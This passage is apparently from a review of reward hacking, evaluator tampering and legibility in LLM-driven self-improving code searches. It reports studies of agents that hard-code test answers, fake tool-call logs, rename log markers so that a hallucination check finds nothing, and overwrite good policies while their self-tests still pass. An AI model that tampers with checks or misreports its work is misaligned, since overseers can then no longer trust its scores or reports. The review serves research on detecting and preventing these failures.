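The other nine problems had faulty tests. Some tests contradicted the problem statement, and others accepted only one of many valid answers, in one case a single arbitrary answer out of a huge number. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference from the clearly specified problems is large. The difference makes sense, because a program that solves the stated problem cannot pass a checker that rejects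 its correct answers.

### Cheating rates of current models

The models in these studies are from 2025 and early 2026, and later ones differ greatly from one another. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from the same release that appeared in a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

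| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be explained by such uncertainty. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for its public tests itself.

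The benchmark's definition of cheating is also wider than evaluator gaming. It includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did harm to finish its task, but it didn't exploit a flaw in the scorer.

How often a model hacks its reward also depends heavily on the task. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of runs on the RE-Bench benchmark and 0.7% on another, HCAST. A low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore some reason for optimism about a model, but a poor estimate of how often it will hack the reward in a particular search.

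Even a low rate can cause trouble in a search, because selection looks for the highest score. Suppose each new candidate independently has a 0.8% chance of containing an exploit. Among 80 candidates, the number in the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, the chance that at least one contains an exploit is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁸⁰ ≈ 47%

At 4.1% per candidate, the chance that at least one candidate contains an exploit is 96%. If that exploit beats every honest candidate's score, the search will probably return it. This calculation treats candidates as independent, but a child can inherit its parent's exploit. Many exploits also raise the score only slightly. Even so, a model that rarely cheats in single runs can still produce a search result that depends on cheating.

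### What intent changes

An LLM can find a much wider range of exploits than blind search can. Blind search finds a flaw only when a random change happens to exploit it, and selection then spreads the change. It can easily find a simple exploit such as returning an empty list, but random mutation would be extremely unlikely to produce the compiler that stored its answers, which took about 2,900 lines. An LLM can work out a possible exploit from the task description and the test results, then write all of it in one edit.

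Recognizing a test doesn't require intent. Lehman and colleagues describe Charles Ofria's attempt to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

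Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment, but replication rates kept improving. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so they had a chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment. The organisms needed many generations of selection to evolve ways around the tests, but an LLM might recognize a test on its first attempt because the task looks like one.

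Whether an LLM intends to cheat is harder to establish. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate had no clear relationship with capability. In some runs, the model's written reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating and the model then went ahead, which is good evidence that it had recognized the problem. In many other runs, the reasoning did not mention cheating.

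AISI also asked models about their actions afterwards. The models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. Intent makes little difference when deciding whether to trust a search result, because an accidental exploit inflates the score as much as a deliberate one.

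Intent matters more for prevention. In genetic programming, the user can specify a goal only through the fitness function. With an LLM, a developer can also explain what the score is supposed to measure and which shortcuts are off limits, but such instructions do not always work. Gabor and colleagues report that agents in ImpossibleBench edited incorrect tests despite explicit orders not to.

A developer can forbid only the exploits they think of, so it matters whether a general warning also prevents others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) introduces a benchmark to study this. It plants detectable exploits in coding tasks, so software can identify a hack without relying on a judge's opinion, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the exploit.

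An instruction that works only some of the time is much less useful in a long search than in a single run. If it halved the 4.1% rate in the earlier example, the chance of at least one exploit among 80 candidates would fall only from 96% to 81%. Fixing the flaw in the scoring rule removes the reward for that exploit no matter how many candidates the search produces, but any other flaws remain. For example, Krcah's second jumping measure no longer rewarded towers that stood still, but evolution then produced poles that fell over.

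## Agents that can change their own tests

Correcting a flaw in a scoring rule helps only as long as the rule does not change. In standard GP, evolved programs cannot modify the fitness function. A self-modifying agent, however, edits files, and depending on how its developers set up the search, those files may include the scoring code, the logs that code reads, or the tests.

An agent tampers with its evaluator when it raises its score by changing the evaluator or the records the evaluator reads, whereas gaming exploits an evaluator that is unchanged. New test cases don't expose tampering if the altered code scores them too, since a script that an agent has changed to report 100% accuracy will do so on any cases. Exposing the change requires an untouched copy of the evaluator or a person who reads the edit.

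### False reports of tool use

When its input became very long, the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model's output showed six Django tests passing, although it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, adds that these false logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent then treated its changes as having passed the tests.

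Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 iterations to see whether agents could fix the fault, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding such imitations and then a second for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

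Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting reports of calls that had not happened. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers in the log with a differently structured record, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing.

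The agent did this without seeing the checking code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden. They report that such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no rates. Hiding the code could not fully protect the evaluator, because the evaluator also depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. A comment in the edited code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". This reads like routine tidying, so the agent may not have meant to defeat the check. Whatever the agent intended, selection on the score would favour agent 114 over agent 96.

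Sakana AI credits the discovery to the DGM's traceable record of every change. That record was easy to use here because the score was suspiciously perfect and two short edits had produced it. A long lineage with hundreds of changed lines per edit would take much more reading.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Developers can prevent some tampering by scoring every agent with code it cannot edit. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agent could edit both the training script and the evaluation script in each workspace.

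Agents told only to improve the metric tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes. No attempt succeeded when a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the workspace produced the score, but this follows from the design, since the agent's edits no longer affected the score. A more informative result is that median running time rose by 25% to 31%, compared with about 2% in control runs where the agent edited nothing.

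The 50% rate is poor evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, which are very weak by today's standards, and any edit to the evaluation script or to the way it reported the metric counted as an attempt. The rate was exactly half with both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the episodes, so one design may have made such edits almost every time and the other almost never.

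Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripted attacks. Locking the scoring code did not stop an attack that read the test data during training. Blocking access to the test data stopped that attack but not edits to the scoring code, so full protection required both measures.

*CoHARL* (2026) describes a search in which the component that proposes edits could have put hidden tests into the agent's prompt. The developers blocked this and checked each proposal for attempts to get around the block. In one search, the check rejected all six proposals over six rounds for this reason, so the search produced no new agent. In the main run, the developers found no access to hidden tests in the five versions they accepted. Six proposals from one search are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that blocking a shortcut doesn't necessarily lead a search to useful edits.

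Someone still has to find the tampering that locks don't prevent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an LLM, GPT 5.6 Luna, to inspect the published records of several systems. The LLM flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of iterations for the DGM, 73.6% for the hyperagents described earlier, and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches over agent workflows.

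These percentages cover seven kinds of violation, including mislabelled sources and incomplete records. An edit can count as a violation without raising any score, so the percentages don't measure the rate of score inflation. When Wang and colleagues planted edits whose status they knew, the auditor located 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag, a change containing ten of them would have about a 48% chance of receiving at least one. The auditor is useful for deciding which changes a person should read, but its raw counts need checking.

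### Scores from self-written tests

Locking the evaluator helps only if the evaluator is trustworthy. When developers have no complete set of tests, they may ask the agent to write its own. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement on five Atari games. Each run began with a weak game-playing program, called a policy, and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, an LLM read the current code and test results, then rewrote the policy and the tests.

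The agent's tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues measured real performance separately, as the average game score over 30 hidden episodes per run. The hidden games behaved a little differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

All 35 pairings of seven models with five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet in 15 of them the policy scored below the reference figure for random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect 1.00 on all five games, but its policy scored 0 on Seaquest, −21 on Pong (which means losing every point), and 7.4 on Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5.

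Some of the gap comes from the experiment's design. The agents could not know how the hidden games would differ, so even a careful tester might have been too optimistic. But the design probably doesn't explain why six of the seven models lost every point at Pong while scoring themselves at least 0.83.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures. In some runs the agent never finds a good policy but passes its tests anyway because they are too easy. In others it finds a good policy and then overwrites it. In one unprotected Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the share of self-tests passed stayed near 100%. Neither failure requires deliberate cheating, because an agent that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into its policy and its tests.

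### The SEAL gate

Guo and colleagues propose a gate called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a hidden audit decides which edits survive. Each round works like this:

1. The system runs basic validity checks on the new policy and tests, and rejects them if a check fails.
2. It runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which has no influence on the decision.
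3. It scores the current policy and the new one on the audit, a fixed set of games that the agent cannot see. Call these scores b and c.
4. It calculates an allowance for noise, which is a fixed fraction of b or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.
5. It accepts the new policy and tests if c is at least b minus the allowance. Otherwise it restores the old policy together with the old tests.
6. It tells the agent only whether it accepted the edit.

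If the current policy scores 14 on the audit and the allowance is 10%, a new policy passes with 12.6 or more. Each new policy is compared with the latest accepted one, so small losses can accumulate. Ten accepted edits that each lost 10% would leave about 35% of the original score.

The experiment compared SEAL with five other conditions. The first had no protection. The second allowed the agent to edit its tests only in ways that made them stricter. The third required a new policy to beat a trivial baseline. In the fourth, the system could reject an edit and restore the old state, as SEAL does, but it based that decision on the agent's own tests. The fifth was SEAL, except that the agent could see the audit scores. The table shows the mean hidden Breakout score over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

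| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Own tests decide | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
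| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL scored higher on average than no protection with every model, but scores varied widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart. Doubao's means and ranges imply that at least one SEAL run scored below 18 and at least one unprotected run scored above 30. Gemini is the only model whose figures are enough to show that every SEAL run beat every unprotected run.

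The methods in this table also differed in how many edits the agents proposed, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on four models with equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep an edit, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to refuse an edit and restore the old state, which doesn't require a hidden audit. But when GPT-5.5's own tests decided, it scored 19.9 in this comparison and 7.2 in the main table, so it is unclear from either comparison how much the audit adds.

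On three other games, SEAL had a higher mean in 9 of 12 pairings of model and game, tied in two and was slightly worse in one. Both ties were at −21 on Pong, the lowest possible score, and a gate can't help an agent that hasn't yet found a good policy to protect.

### When the evidence is too weak for any gate

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what any gate can achieve using only the evidence that the agent sees. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects an edit that does no harm, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

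α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence from harmless and harmful edits. It is the largest difference between any event's probability under harmless edits and its probability under harmful ones. TV is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution for both kinds of edit, and 1 if the evidence separates them perfectly.

The gate accepts harmless edits with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, so these probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the limit above.

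Suppose the only evidence about an edit is whether it passes the agent's tests, and that 95% of harmless edits and 75% of harmful ones pass. Accepting every edit that passes then means rejecting 5% of harmless edits and accepting 75% of harmful ones. A different rule can lower one error rate by raising the other, but the total variation distance (TV) between the test results of harmless and harmful edits is 0.2, so the two rates must add up to at least 80% and at least one must be 40% or higher.

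Because TV depends on the tests, and Guo and colleagues did not measure it in their experiments, the limit doesn't show that self-written tests are always weak evidence. The same inequality applies to a hidden audit, so adding one helps only if its results make harmful edits easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

An audit can also rank policies wrongly. In a longer SEAL run with DeepSeek, the second accepted policy raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the run kept the worse of the two accepted policies.

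More audit games would reduce errors due to chance, but they wouldn't help if deployment changed the environment. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) exam ​ines this problem in simulated games where other players adapt. In one set of tests on a small poker game, 2.5% of apparent improvements turned out to be losses after opponents had adapted for one step, and 51.7% did after eight.

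### Why a hidden audit can still leak

Reusing an audit gradually reveals information about it, even if the agent sees only "accept" or "reject". With one proposal per round, ten rounds can produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) different sequences of answers. The agent's next edit can depend on which sequence occurred, so that edit is no longer independent of the audit games. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to several methods, citing the SEAL paper among them.

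Their own gate, REUSE, divides a permitted error rate among all the possible histories of decisions. Suppose the permitted rate is 5%, the agent makes one proposal per round, and the gate has accepted two of the first ten. Those two acceptances could have fallen in 45 different pairs of rounds. After further divisions for the round number and the number of acceptances, the error rate allowed for the eleventh proposal is

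0.05 / (11 × 12 × 3 × 4 × 45) ≈ 0.0000007

Even if the gate used all of this on a single test, a new agent would have to solve 21 tasks that the current one fails, without failing any that the current one solves. Few real improvements would be large enough to pass on the 60 tasks that the DGM used to test most of its agents.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a statistically much easier problem, classification with 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples. An LLM proposed changes to a machine-learning pipeline over 200 rounds. Under one common selection rule, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted no such changes in 60 runs.

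That experiment doesn't show that accept-or-reject answers leaked enough to do harm. A simpler gate also accepted no useless changes, although it only divided its error rate by the number of comparisons and made no correction for leakage. It did miss many real improvements on the smaller evaluation set. Accepting useless changes also did little damage there. Always taking the best candidate meant accepting many of them, but it ended with an improvement of 7.04 points, against 7.02 for REUSE.

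Exact scores reveal far more than single decisions. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes an attack that used 8,000 released scores to overfit a small audit. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials, but failed in every trial when the audit rounded its scores or used a fresh subsample each time. This supports SEAL's rule of withholding scores, at least for long searches. In a ten-round run, the decisions alone probably reveal little.

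### Coevolved tests

Evolutionary computation has a precedent for tests that change during a search. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) evolved sorting networks, which are simple programs that compare and swap numbers in a fixed order. The goal was to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known network needed 60. Ordinary evolution, with 65,536 networks, found one that needed 65. Hillis noticed that after a few generations most tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished better networks from worse ones.

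He therefore evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and its fitness was the number of those inputs that the network at the same location failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it became more common. The best network found this way needed 61 comparisons.

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) reviews several ways that later work found such systems can go wrong. One is cycling, in which a population loses abilities that worked against earlier opponents and has to evolve them again. This can happen because each population has to beat only its current opponents. One remedy is a hall of fame, which stores the best opponents from past generations and keeps using them as tests. As the hall of fame grows, the current opponents matter less, and the system becomes more like ordinary evolution against a fixed set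 of tests.

Disengagement happens when one population gets so far ahead that scores no longer distinguish between members of the other. If every network fails every test, all networks have the same fitness, so selection can't favor any of them, and both populations drift. A possible remedy is to slightly lower the fitness of any test that defeats every opponent, so that the hardest tests don't take over the test population.

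Both problems have counterparts in the Atari runs. The Breakout policy whose performance rose, fell and rose again looks like cycling, and self-tests that nearly every policy passes are as uninformative as tests that every network fails. Keeping old tests might therefore help an agent retain what it has learned, as a hall of fame does, provided the tests were good.

The analogy doesn't extend to the incentives. Hillis's tests gained fitness only when a network failed, and neither population could change what counted as sorted. In the Atari experiment, one agent wrote both the policy and the tests, nothing rewarded it for a test that exposed a fault, and it could also change the measure of success. What Cartlidge calls collusion is a closer match. If two populations of chess players both deliberately lose every game as Black, each wins half its games and neither improves. Unlike the Atari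 agent, though, the players can't change what counts as a win, because the rules of chess are fixed.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators evolve but holds them to a fixed standard. In each epoch of the search, a frozen LLM evaluator, such as a code reviewer, grades the agents while the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of human or objective judgments. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the epoch only if it does better on that set, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Agents cannot edit the code that runs this process.

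In some experiments, Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new evaluators for rejecting work that a replaced evaluator had accepted. When the work was scientific papers, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI authors. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent from the full system solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. These percentages are consistent with 112 scored attempts, in which case the lead is eight attempts and could be due to luck.

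## Evolved solutions that people cannot read

Many of the checks described so far rely on a person reading what the search has produced, which can fail in three ways. The code can be hard to follow because it is long, tangled or full of parts that do nothing. It can also be easy to follow without anyone being able to explain why it works so well. Finally, its comments can misdescribe it, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 disabled a check and labelled the edit a change of format.

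Each problem needs a different remedy. Simplifying code helps people parse it, but explaining why code succeeds usually takes experiments, and finding a misleading comment requires comparing it with what the code does. GP trees have no comments, so the GP literature covers only the first two problems.

### A formula before and after simplification

Suppose GP evolves this formula:

(X₀ + 0 × 3 × X₁) + (X₁ + X₁ + X₁)

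The product that starts with zero is an intron, and the last three terms add up to 3 × X₁. The formula therefore simplifies to X₀ + 3 × X₁, which has 5 nodes instead of 13. Both redundancies come from an example by Banzhaf and Bakurov, who argue that only the simplified program needs explaining, because the rest has no effect on behaviour.

A simplified formula can still be hard to understand. *EvoSpeak* (2025) gives an example scheduling rule containing the term exp(PT/TIS), where PT is a job's processing time and TIS is its time in the system. The term is about 2.7 when the two times are equal and about 1.1 when the job has been in the system ten times as long as it takes to process. These values are easy to work out, but they don't explain why combining the term with four other branches, a maximum and a logarithm produces good schedules.

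EvoSpeak has an LLM explain such rules in plain language. The paper defines the explanation to depend only on the formula. Someone still has to compare it with the schedules the rule produces, because a fluent but wrong explanation would be as harmful as a misleading code comment.

### A circuit that relied on the physics of its chip

The best-known example of an unexplained success is an electronic circuit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a 10 × 10 block of cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock and no external components that could measure time. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long.

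Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the cells. Because the length was fixed, candidates could not bloat. Thompson loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. With a population of 50, the last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

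Thompson knew every cell's settings and could draw the complete wiring diagram. Thompson traced all the paths that led to the output and eliminated the cells and wires that weren't on them, which were about half of the total. Thompson then looked for the largest set of cells that could be held constant without changing the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells that mattered.

Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers treat a cell as a device that outputs 0 or 1 and affects other cells only through wires, which leaves out the physical effects that the evolved circuit used.

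The circuit also depended on temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

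Later laboratory tests explained part of the mechanism by showing that the unconnected cells lay beside sensitive signal paths and altered their timing. But the circuit also responded correctly to the length of a high input pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, even though the circuit's signals were static during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behavior, and the tests did not establish where the circuit stored the information about the pulse's length.

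### Small programs that people can read

These examples are one-sided, because many people use GP because they want models they can read. Unlike the weights of a neural network, a short formula shows which inputs matter and how they combine. *Less is More* (Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues, 2022) calls evolutionary computation, and GP in particular, a key way to discover interpretable models.

Virgolin and colleagues also warn that the field often fails to produce interpretable models. On SRBench, a large benchmark for fitting formulas to data, several algorithms produced models with more than 100 components on average. Based on their experience, they consider such models too large to interpret, and they recommend searching among small models from the start. That search is still hard, and ordinary crossover and mutation do it poorly because they replace whole blocks.

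Even a small formula can be hard to read. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) says that readability also depends on whether the functions are intuitive, whether the formula breaks into familiar parts, and what its inputs mean. Virgolin and colleagues report that in clinical work, finding out what users needed took several sessions with them. They call for user studies because a shorter formula may not be clearer to the person using it.

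### What an LLM editor changes

An LLM editor should make code easier to read, because it can give functions descriptive names, divide code into familiar parts and describe each edit in a sentence. LLM-written code can still deteriorate, as the measurements of structural erosion showed, but it rarely looks like a bloated GP tree.

Explaining why a scaffold works is harder, because much of its effect depends on the model running it. A prompt may be clear, but nobody can work out from it exactly how a neural network will respond. The search can exploit quirks of the model that do not appear in the text, just as evolution exploited quirks of Thompson's chip. Testing a scaffold with another model, as the DGM's developers did, is like moving the circuit to another part of the chip.

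### Prompts found by searching over tokens

Even the advantage in parsing disappears when an LLM doesn't write the candidates. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) introduces PromptQuine, which starts with a prompt that contains a few solved examples and evolves a list of which tokens to keep. Mutations delete tokens at random, and selection keeps the prompts that score best. The search cannot add or reorder words, so the surviving examples often turn into gibberish.

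According to the abstract, these prompts always match or beat the best automatic optimizers, but the main text describes their performance as only comparable on a range of tasks. In a pilot study, pruning just "this", "to be" and "have the" turned a grammatical instruction into "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%.

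The shortened sentence is still easy to understand, but it is hard to see why it works better. Wang and colleagues found that neither human intuition nor existing methods for estimating each token's importance could reliably predict which tokens to delete. They also found that greedy pruning in different random orders led to prompts with very different scores, so a token's value depended on which others remained.

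An earlier study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), examined even stranger-looking prompts. It used a small language model's gradients to search for ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen continuation. One prompt that led to "attack the body's own tissues" began with "autoimmune" and ended with "they", with punctuation and word fragments in between.

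These prompts are hard to parse, but experiments uncovered some structure in them. About 20% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the output, probably because the search had to fill exactly ten places. The last token was usually essential and often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the others were keywords loosely related to the continuation's meaning, and the rest were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

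### Reward hacks in plain language

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether a search that produces ordinary language reveals the exploits it finds. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Qwen3-30B-A3B carried out the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts. For comparison, they trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning (RL) and examined its written reasoning.

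| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Choosing the hinted answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to simulated users who express speculative or delusional ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI too much |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then criticize the answer | Leaving out the criticism, because the grader reads it |

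Their main measure was how often an LLM judge found the exploit described in the prompt or the reasoning when the model had used it. In all three environments, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit more often than the reasoning of RL models that hacked at similar rates. One prompt told the model to select whatever answer the grading code named, regardless of factual accuracy.

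In most of the GEPA runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer to look for reward hacks, because the optimizer models seemed reluctant to suggest exploits. Without that instruction, results on Hinted MMLU were almost the same, but GEPA found the exploits in the other two environments much less often. In Word Chain, only one run without the instruction hacked more than 60% of the time. Its prompts described the exploit in 32% of cases, compared with 93% for prompts written with the instruction and 1% for the RL models' reasoning. The instruction therefore matters a great deal for at least one exploit, although one run is little evidence for the exact size of the effect.

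The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels. It was less reliable on reasoning than on prompts, because reasoning often describes what a model is doing without giving the motive. For the RL models that hacked most often in Targeted Sycophancy, the measured rate was 45%, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a different judge would have measured about 75%.

They also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which favours prompts in the comparison. They don't expect prompts to have this advantage for complex coding exploits, where written reasoning often reveals the exploit. The result therefore applies best to simple habits such as flattery and overconfidence, and less well to a self-modifying agent that works out how to alter a log.

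An exploit described in a prompt doesn't always work, either. Among 56 Hinted MMLU prompts that caused little hacking, 30 still contained instructions to hack. Most of those 30 prompts told the model to repeat an earlier answer, while the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction for one such prompt, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

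Occasionally a prompt caused hacking without describing it. In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts told the model never to use a weak connection and always to make the chain three words long. When there was no good three-word chain, the model would use a weak connection and not mention that it was weak. Each instruction is clear and looks harmless, but the reader has to work out what happens when they conflict.

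### Shortening and editing the prompts

Long prompts also contain instructions that have no effect on the reward, which makes the important ones harder to find. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into removable pieces, such as sentences, list items and clauses. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini used a record of every earlier attempt and its score to propose five combinations of pieces to delete. The method kept each version that no other version beat on both length and reward.

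For four of the best-scoring prompts, the table shows the shortest version that kept at least 90% of the original reward. Lengths are in characters.

| Prompt | Original length | Shortened length | Original reward | Shortened reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, hint in grading code | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Hinted MMLU, hint in an earlier answer | 1,504 | 646 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
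| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

In every environment, some prompts could lose more than half their length and still keep at least 95% of their reward. The shortened prompts described the exploit as often as the originals, so shortening is useful before a safety review. However, it can also remove the reason for an instruction. The shortened Word Chain prompt still lists phrases containing "the" but has lost the heading that explained why they were there.

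Biddulph and Carroll also asked an LLM to delete the parts of a prompt that caused hacking. In Word Chain, this cut the hacking rate from 47% to 25% when they described the exploit to the LLM. When they gave it only a general definition of hacking, the rate fell only to 43%. The LLM left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it could not see that users were asking for a critique. A reviewer therefore needs to know the task as well as the prompt.

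### Why the search method affects readability

All these searches selected candidates for performance and gave no direct credit for readability. They differed in how they made new candidates. An LLM writes GEPA's prompts, so they are nearly always in ordinary language. A search that deletes or replaces single tokens can reach many strings that an LLM would be unlikely to write, and it keeps those that score well.

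A developer can therefore make prompts unreadable by adding a step to the search. If GEPA produced a clear prompt and a token-deletion search then shortened it to save money, the result could be gibberish even though an LLM wrote the original. Biddulph and Carroll's shortening method is safer because it removes meaningful units of text and then has an LLM repair the grammar.

The drawback of requiring ordinary language is that it excludes any effective prompt that looks like nonsense, and in two of the three environments no GEPA prompt fully matched RL's reward. For a prompt that people need to review, readability is probably worth losing a few points.

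### Following a whole run

Even if every candidate is readable, there may be too many to follow. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and researchers as they explored a ShinkaEvolve run of just 50 programs. One participant said of the interface, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Participants wanted to know which ideas the search had tried and which looked promising, but they mostly saw code and scores.

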